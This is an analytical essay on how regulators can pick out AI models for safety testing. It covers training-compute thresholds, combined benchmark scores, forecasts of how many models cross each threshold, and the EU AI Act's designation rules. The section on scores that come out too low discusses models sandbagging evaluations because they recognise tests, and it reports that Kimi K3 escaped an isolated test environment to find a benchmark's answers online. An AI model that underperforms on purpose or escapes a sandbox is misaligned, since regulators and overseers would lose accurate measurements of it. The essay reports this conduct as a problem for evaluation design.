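One problem with using training compute as a filter is that some uses of compute add far more ability than others. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and receives a reward for good answers. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it with less than 10% more compute. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering. The essay judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would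 have changed almost nothing.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is now out of date. When they wrote, later training usually added about 1% to the total, and they expected that it would not let a model skip a generation. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later training of a smaller model.

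The EU's AI Act counts reinforcement learning toward the compute total. This helps more as reinforcement learning's share of compute grows, and in 2025 the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. But a simple total gives every operation the same weight. A weighted total would need a ratio for converting reinforcement learning compute into equivalent pretraining compute, and nobody has measured one that holds across models.

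The second problem the essay describes is computation outside the model's own training run. A developer may have a stronger model write synthetic training data, or build a separate model to grade answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data came to about 25% of the pretraining budget. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total, but Order 14110 did not.

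Regulators could widen the definition further, but they would have trouble deciding where to stop. Suppose a small company trains a model on text from a frontier model. If the new model's compute total includes only the compute used to generate that text, it leaves out most of the compute that made the text useful. If it also includes the frontier model's training compute, almost any small model trained on such text would exceed the threshold.

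The third problem is that a model's ability also depends on the tools and computing budget it gets after training, and neither changes its training compute. Transformer suggests also counting the compute a model spends on answers, but that depends on the customer, and nobody knows it before release. A more convincing reply is that any measurement of the model alone has the same weakness. Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, testers can give it good tools and a large computing budget. The filter will still miss a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous only with good tools.

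The essay predicts that the most advanced capabilities will keep appearing among the models with the most compute. It does not recommend giving up on compute as a measure, which in its view only has to identify the models that deserve attention.

Training compute is a poor way to rank models at the frontier, but it can still separate them from models far behind. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the most of any known model. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Ho puts GPT-5's compute at around a fifth of Grok 4's, or roughly 10^26, so an outsider could not say whether it exceeds the American threshold. But both models are clearly above 10^25. The uncertainty in these estimates is a reason to set the threshold well below the largest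 training runs, where an error of two or three times won't exempt a leading model.

### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, made a broader criticism in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's paper on thresholds draws on her essay and disputes both the inference from compute to capability and the inference from capability to risk.

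On capability, Cohere points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. But thresholds count operations rather than parameters, which weakens the example. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so by the formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. A threshold could still fall between the two and cover only the weaker model. But both fall below 10^25 operations, so the pair doesn't show that a threshold at that level sorts frontier models wrongly.

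Cohere's point that risk depends on more than compute is harder to answer. The same model may be harmless when it searches a historical archive and dangerous when it summarises patients' notes in a hospital. A small model trained on toxic or private data can do harm, and safety training can make a large model less likely to do so. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage without considering whether the power goes to a refrigerator or a live wire.

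Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They say most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would have rules on hiring tools depend on how a system is used, and copyright rules apply to every general-purpose model. They fault Hooker for treating an initial filter as a final judgment. The developer of a large but harmless model would have to run a round of tests, after which the regulator could relax the requirements.

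That reply covers harmless models above the compute threshold but not dangerous ones below it. Nobody is required to test models below the threshold, so no later stage catches the dangerous ones. Hooker's evidence about small models mainly concerns these misses. Nobody knows how common they are, because testers have spent little time on such models.

Some of Cohere's other complaints are about how compute is counted. Many products combine several models, and a regulator could add up their compute or treat each model separately. Adding it up may exaggerate the risk, but treating each model separately may overlook what they can do together. Models that work in many languages need extra compute for each language, so they may cross a threshold without being any more dangerous. Developers can also game the rules. Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models applied only to those trained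 "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could have avoided it by mixing in enough other text. Both sides want agreed standards, which would settle much of this.

### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries from 12 developers. Two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, though Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch can't rule out that they exceed it. The list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 is certainly higher.

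The best guide to the present number is a forecast by Kumar and Manning (2025), *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. Then they divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

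| End of year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | Released that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The main figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The number of models above each fixed compute threshold grows by more every year, while the number trained with close to as much compute as the largest run stays about the same.

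Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast for the higher threshold, with around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. The agreement adds only limited reassurance because both forecasts rely on Epoch's database. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within its 90% intervals, but this was an easy test because they had used the same years to build the method.

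Training runs above the EU's compute threshold, which only a few companies could afford in 2023, are now routine for leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

The regulator's workload also depends on what counts as a model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The count would be much higher under a law that included every such variant, or every company that substantially modifies another developer's model. Neither forecast includes models that developers keep for their own use.

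### Fixed and moving lines

Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act each set a compute threshold and left officials to revise it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models with less compute. They also let small companies build strong models, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare those companies. Heim and Koessler, like Transformer, would also raise it when tests find nothing dangerous. Cheaper chips are a weaker reason for change, because they lower the price of a given amount of compute without making it more dangerous.

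Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would soon overwhelm testers. At the older threefold annual rate, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25. AISI tested just over 30 models in two years. A threshold that low could trigger only light requirements, such as notifying the regulator or running automated benchmarks.

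Kumar and Manning examine an alternative, a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. A regulator could look up the largest run every three months and require tests for any new model within a factor of ten of it. The workload would stay at around 15 models a year, which is manageable if several institutes share it. Because the threshold would be fixed for three months at a time, developers would know in advance whether a planned model falls under the rule.

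With a relative line, though, one company's larger training run can exempt its rivals' models from testing. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the line would be 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model with ten times as much compute, the line would rise to 5 × 10^26, and its rivals could release new models almost as large as Grok 4 without any duty to test them. The regulator would also need to know about the largest run, which its developer might prefer to keep secret.

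The more serious problem is that a relative threshold would rise whether or not the models below it were safe. Epoch finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the threshold would rise with it. Researchers account for both compute and efficiency with a measure called effective compute, the amount of computation a model would have needed with older methods. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, the effective compute of the most capable model exempt from testing would grow 50-fold each year, or 2,500-fold over two years. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the two-year increase would still be 225-fold. Such an increase is tolerable only if testers have already examined models of similar ability and found them harmless.

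Defining the threshold in effective compute would correct for the drift. Heim and Koessler advise against it because the result depends on the benchmark used to compare models, and publishing the figures could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. Estimates of the yearly gain range from twofold to fiftyfold, so a developer could also dispute almost any figure in court. Cohere would instead select the models that score highest on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This would track ability more closely, but nobody would know which models it covered until after training.

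A regulator could use two compute thresholds. A low, fixed one would trigger notices and simple screening, which take little effort even for hundreds of models, and a movable one would trigger the tests that take weeks of expert time. The movable threshold should rise only after testers have cleared the models that would then be exempt from full testing. If they find that a model can help with a serious attack, the threshold should stay where it is, even as the number of models above it grows.

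## Capability benchmarks as the second filter

Benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than how much compute went into training it. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe how a regulator could turn benchmark scores into a testing threshold. They wrote it for the European Commission's research centre because the AI Act's stricter duties apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

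### From several benchmarks to one score

The method starts with benchmarks that cover different skills. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six:

- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes.
- **MATH level 5:** the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics set.
- **HumanEval:** short programming exercises.
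- **SWE-bench Verified:** repairs to real software, of which they would use 50 out of 500.
- **MLE-bench Lite:** machine-learning engineering tasks.

The last two test agents. The worked illustration uses only the first four, which Hobbhahn and colleagues ran on 33 models.

Principal component analysis, which summarises many related numbers with a few, is used to combine the benchmark scores. On a graph with one axis for each benchmark, each model is a point. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is used as the measure of its general capability.

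Some benchmarks spread models out more than others and would dominate the result. To prevent this, the method first standardises each score by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. The formula is:

**capability score = sum over all benchmarks of p × (x − m) ÷ s**

Here x is the model's score on a benchmark, m is the average, s is the standard deviation, and p is the benchmark's share in the first component. A model with average scores gets zero. With the numbers from the 33 models, the formula becomes:

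**capability score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25**

Each benchmark score is entered as a fraction, so 71.4% is 0.714. The regulator then chooses a reference model that only just belongs among the most advanced, and its score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. They chose it arbitrarily and thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

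Once the scores are standardised, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the combined score, so a plain average would give nearly the same ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version like this, which a regulator would find easier to explain and to defend in court. With either version, models with the same score can have quite different strengths, because the first component accounts for 69% of the variation between models and the second for another 18%.

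### Qwen and Llama

In the illustration, comparing Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B with Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B shows how the score differs from a compute count.

| Benchmark | Weight | Qwen's score | Weight × score | Llama's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.714 | 1.856 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.449 | 1.468 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.603 | 1.387 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
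| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.823 | 1.630 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Sum | | | 6.341 | | 5.758 |
| Sum − 5.25 | | | **1.09** | | **0.51** |

Rounding the weights makes these results about 0.02 too low, but correcting for this would still leave Qwen above GPT-4o's 0.99 and Llama well below it. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would reverse their positions, with Llama above the threshold at about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations and Qwen below it at 7.9 × 10^24.

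Benchmarks can catch models that the compute filter misses, but only if somebody runs them on models below the compute threshold. A regulator who ran benchmarks only on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would not have tested Qwen.

Close calls are a problem here too. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it over the threshold. When Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random errors to the scores, typically of 2.5 percentage points, only about nine of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Dropping any single benchmark reversed 3% to 4% of pairs. The ranking as a whole is stable, but a small error could still change the result for a model near the threshold, and a second run would be a cheap precaution there.

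### Cost limits and cut-offs

As a rule of thumb, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. For such a benchmark, the regulator would specify a smaller set of tasks.

Evaluators could also stop testing a model early if it scores poorly on capability benchmarks. In an illustrative scheme, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro takes no further tests. The others go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively, and only the models that remain take the agent tests. Of the 33 models in the illustration, 19 would have stopped after MMLU-Pro.

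Every six months, the regulator would replace outdated benchmarks and move the threshold to keep up with the most advanced models. Like a relative compute threshold, a threshold that moves this way can exempt models that nobody has shown to be safe.

### Which of the six still separate models

Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. Several of the benchmarks they chose were close to saturation when they wrote.

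| Benchmark | Best score among the 33 models | Their view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.0% | Plausibly saturated |
| MATH level 5 | 95.2% | Apparently not saturated |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3% | Possibly almost saturated |
| GPQA-diamond | 71.7% | Clearly not saturated |

In late 2026, HumanEval and MATH level 5 are almost certainly useless for distinguishing leading models. By developers' figures, the best models had also passed 90% on GPQA-diamond and SWE-bench Verified by the first half of 2026, and MMLU-Pro started with less room for improvement than GPQA-diamond. MLE-bench Lite may still show some differences. If two models both score at least 95% on all four question sets, their capability scores can differ by at most 0.51, about the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

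The one-point rule can also fail to detect saturation. If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, good models will level off near 95% and the benchmark will never count as saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

Saturation matters less for a filter than for a leaderboard, because a filter only has to separate models near its threshold. The four question sets would still do that if the threshold stayed at GPT-4o's level, but they fail when it rises with the most capable models, as the AI Act's definition requires.

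Newer agent tests still separate the leading models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 65.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. But agent tests are expensive. PaperBench costs about $9,500 per evaluation, more than nine times the $1,000 limit. The limit therefore pushes regulators towards benchmarks that no longer separate the leading models, unless they use small subsets of the expensive ones. Subsets predict how models rank better than they predict exact scores, so there is good reason to compare a new model with a reference model tested on the same subset under the same conditions.

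### METR's longer tasks

The best models had also begun to exhaust METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

In November METR published results on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, provided a computer could check the answers. The task length they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it more than triples in the six months between updates of a regulator's benchmarks, so new tasks need to be much too hard for current models when the regulator adopts them.

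METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but somebody has to read the answers, which makes the tasks too slow for a quick screen and the scores fairly easy for a developer to dispute.

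An easier way to extend a benchmark's life is to demand more reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's older tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80%. This is a fair point about whether a model can replace an engineer, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

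### Other ways to combine scores

The most widely used composite is now probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-takers' ability together. This can put models on the same scale even if they took different benchmarks, which helps when old benchmarks are no longer useful. However, few benchmarks cover enough generations of models to connect them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* acknowledges this limit in its own analysis of progress.

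AI companies and their evaluators already use the index to follow trends. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's own estimate. The two figures may not conflict, because they cover different periods. METR used the index in its investigation of Anthropic and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which a regulator who screens only public models would not see.

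The ADeLe Team, a research group that evaluates models by what each task demands, objects to both the index and principal component analysis because they derive their scales from whichever models and benchmarks are in the data. If nearly all models in a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability explains none of the differences between them and disappears from the result. Researchers who analysed different collections of models have found one, two or three underlying abilities.

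This is a serious objection for a regulator looking for new dangers, because an ability that only one or two models have just acquired will hardly affect the main component, and those models may need testing most.

ADeLe instead fixes 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A rubric rates how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's answers show the level it can reach. A predictor then estimates whether the model will succeed on new questions. On kinds of task it was not trained on, the predictor ranked a random question the model got right above a random one the model got wrong 73% to 85% of the time across the 15 models tested, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings also show what benchmarks measure. MMLU-Pro scored 17% for validity because most of the abilities its questions demand are not the ones its designers set out to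 test.

ADeLe's published version dates from March 2025 and needs harder material to test today's agents. To decide which models need full testing from its profile of 18 numbers, someone would also have to set a threshold for each ability or combine the numbers into one score. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* uses ADeLe to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose under EU law, and it combines the results into a single measure. The separate numbers would be more useful for choosing which dangers to test.

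An average can also overstate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts which convert index scores into task lengths greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. In a safety screen, an overestimate mostly wastes testers' time, but it is worse to miss a strong and dangerous skill because the model's average is modest.

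### Vanschoren's two tiers

Vanschoren, who also worked on the principal-component proposal, designed his two-tier scheme partly to avoid that error. The first tier is a cheap screen for every general-purpose model. It combines capability benchmarks with short tests for manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated chats with users.

A model that shows a warning sign in those short tests goes on to the second tier whatever its general score. So do models above the capability threshold and those meant for high-risk fields. Tests in the second tier cover specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and decide what counts as a warning sign.

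The scheme is sensible, but the extra tests in its first tier are its least developed. Vanschoren describes the evaluation of manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. One of his examples is an OpenAI benchmark in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, and it isn't obvious how well this predicts a model's effect on people. Tests for hacking are much more mature but appear only in the second tier. A model that has a middling general score and behaves well in chat, but is unusually good at breaking into networks, could pass the first tier unnoticed unless its developer declared a high-risk use.

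### Scores that come out too low

A screen that exempts weak models gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. A small amount of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could be enough to gain the exemption. Qwen was only 0.115 above GPT-4o, so losing just over five percentage points on MATH would have taken it below the threshold. The early cut-offs make sandbagging even easier, since a model has to fail only the first test.

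Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation will deter most companies from sandbagging, because customers read low scores as a sign of a poor product. This argument holds for published scores but is weaker for a confidential run done only for the regulator, because the company can still advertise its higher scores. Their other remedies are stronger. They would forbid training on the test questions, specify exactly how to run each test, and let the regulator's result override the company's if the regulator gets a much better score with the same method. Agent tests would still be easier to sandbag than question sets, because their results depend so much on the tools.

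Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In the illustration, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.66, although DeepSeek had built it from V3, which scored 1.83. R1 reasons at length, and it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this result is wrong. But R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its testing at the first cut-off, and a regulator without V3 for comparison might have accepted the score.

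Such errors often show up when scores from different tests are compared. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, got 80.5% on HumanEval and 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give about 10%. Anyone who saw both scores would suspect a fault, but a tester who stopped after MMLU-Pro would have only the low score. It would be worth giving every model at least two different tests before exempting it.

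A model might also underperform on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and well-known public question sets must be among the easiest to recognise. A model that had learned to expect restrictions after a high score could answer badly on purpose. Its developer would probably notice this on general benchmarks, since developers train for high scores and look into disappointing ones. People have less reason to investigate a poor score on questions about weapons, because that result is welcome. Testers can check for this by comparing the score with the model's results on unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty, or by giving the model extra training to see whether the missing ability suddenly appears.

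Contamination, by contrast, usually makes scores too high, either because test questions have leaked into the training data or because the model looks up the answers. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. When a benchmark is used as a screen, an inflated score usually leads only to an unnecessary full test. An inflated score for the reference model does more damage because it raises the threshold for every other model.

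Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that companies can test themselves, and they suggest hidden questions as a check. The United States goes further by keeping a hacking benchmark classified.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

General scores can miss a specific danger even when everyone runs the tests honestly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by early November. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general coding material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

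Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version trained without those cuts. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released one 81%. Since Moonshot had kept the general coding material, a general benchmark would probably show a much smaller difference, if any. A developer could presumably also add hacking material to a model's training data without raising its general score much.

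Constantin reports that Kimi K3, the previous model, scored 33.3% on the hacking test. The new model scored more than twice that, while the score on Moonshot AI's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 56% to 61%. Percentage points on different tests aren't equivalent, but a regulator who saw only the coding result would have had no reason to expect such a large rise in the hacking score.

Even so, both scores went up. Without the cuts, the hacking score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that. Broad training seems to improve hacking ability too, so general capability is a reasonable first guess at which models to examine, though it is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

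Claude Mythos Preview is a similar but less clear example. AISI found that its hacking ability was far above the earlier trend, while Marcus cites a chart showing it near the trend on the Epoch index. Zvi grants that one can argue Mythos was also a step change in general progress if only public models are counted.

Regulators could narrow the gap with fairly little extra testing by adding a short hacking test and a set of biology questions to the first tier. A model that did well on either would go on to fuller testing, whatever its average score. Regulators would have to repeat both tests after substantial further training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so a hacking result for K3 would have been poor evidence of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

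## How EU law selects models and scales their testing

The European Union's AI Act defines its strictest class of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, by capability, but in practice it identifies them by training compute. Its duties fall on the provider, usually the developer that first offers the model in the EU. Most of the duties for ordinary general-purpose models involve producing documents, while providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them for serious dangers and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies them. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

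| Status | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Over 10^23 training operations, and able to produce language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Presumed systemic-risk model | Over 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Designated systemic-risk model | A Commission decision under Annex XIII | The same testing and safety duties, from the day the provider learns of the decision |
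| Modified model | Over a third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |

### The 10^23 line

The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but this description sets no measurable threshold, so the Commission uses training compute and type of output as a rough test. The Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) treat a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the Commission chose 10^23 floating-point operations as the typical compute for such a model. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach that figure.

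A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech passes the test but falls outside the rules because it isn't general-purpose. The rules do cover a broadly capable model below the compute threshold, though the Commission expects such cases to be exceptional. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the compute threshold and another 126 that might have.

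These providers have to test for dangerous capabilities only if their model is also in the systemic-risk class. They must record any tests they ran and the results, and show them to the AI Office on request. Open-source providers are exempt even from this, so a company can publish the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations without keeping a test record for the regulator.

### Notice before training

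Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that compute was one of the relevant approximations of capability when the Act took effect, and describes the threshold as initial.

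A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before training starts. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold. The notice gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it.

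The European Commission has also settled some of the disputes about what to count. As a general rule, providers include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they threw away. They may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red teaming
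- failed experiments
- separate models used to grade answers during training
- the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one

Because of the last exclusion, a company can transfer much of a frontier model's ability into a smaller one and stay below the threshold.

The Commission considers a model to be the same model throughout any further development by its provider after the main pretraining run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would count as one model. Providers therefore don't have to file a notice for every variant, but they must keep assessing the risks as the model changes. The rules can also apply to a model that a company never sells, if the company uses it internally to provide a product or service to others.

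### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it sends its notice by arguing that the model won't match the most advanced ones. It can support this with benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts. The provider has to supply the evidence, and the Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold but did poorly on Hobbhahn and colleagues' combined benchmark score. A provider with a new model like this could use the scores to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This argument gets stronger over time, because the Commission does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. A model with Llama's scores is much further behind the frontier in late 2026 than it was in 2024.

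The Act also lets a provider argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. A provider that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons must still evaluate it, though it can present the refusals as a way of reducing the risk. This is sensible, since testing is needed to learn whether the safeguards work.

The duties continue after a provider files an argument, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider therefore can't use a weak argument to delay testing until after release.

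The procedure can exempt a weak model that took a lot of compute, but it can't identify a strong model that took little, such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. Under Article 51, a model that matches the most capable models belongs in the class regardless of its compute. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks in a delegated act (a secondary rule that updates the law), only compute triggers the duty to notify. The provider of a strong, low-compute model could therefore be required to do full testing without having to tell anyone that the model exists.

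### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can fill that gap by designating a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII to the Act lists seven criteria:

1. **Parameters:** how many the model has.
2. **Training data:** its quality or size, measured for example in tokens.
3. **Training compute:** the number of operations, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training.
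4. **Inputs and outputs:** whether the model handles text, images, biological sequences or several types, and how it compares with the state of the art for each.
5. **Capabilities:** benchmark and evaluation results, including the range of tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use.
6. **Reach:** whether it has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of how widely businesses use it.
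7. **End users:** how many have registered.

The first three describe what went into the model, so they repeat much of what a compute count shows. The fourth lets the Commission consider what kind of material a model produces, although a model that handles only biological sequences would usually not count as general-purpose. The fifth is the most useful for finding a small but highly capable model.

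European Commission officials must make an overall assessment, and the Annex gives no weights or pass marks. Designation is therefore flexible but hard for providers to predict. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal.

The reach criterion contains the Annex's only number. If at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. This meets one of the seven criteria, but it does not create a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities or poses a systemic risk. The Commission must still decide whether to designate the model, so a provider with 10,000 business customers has no automatic duty to test.

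### Measuring reach

The number of registered businesses using a model is a poor measure of how many people it affects, because one business might be a two-person design studio and another a bank that offers the model to ten million account holders. The reach of open-weight models is even harder to measure, since people can download and run them on their own computers without registering.

The Commission's research centre has proposed a different measure, reach, which *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The count would include access through user interfaces and APIs. Providers would start reporting their figures once they passed a set level, which is meant to spare small providers the work. The Commission would set a separate threshold for considering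 whether a model poses systemic risks.

The argument for using reach is that some harms depend more on how widely a model is used than on how capable it is. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues give bias as an example. A model that slightly favours some job applicants over others has a small effect in one office and a large one across a continent, whether or not it is at the frontier. A reach trigger would therefore catch models that both compute and capability filters miss. It would catch them only after release, but that matters less for a harm that builds up gradually than for one that a single user could cause on the first day.

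A court might overturn a designation based only on a model's reach. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model lacks such capabilities and can't pose a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities, and that Recital 111 mentions reach as an alternative to capability. The Commission's reading fits the Annex better, because its user criteria would otherwise have little purpose.

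### What the Code of Practice requires

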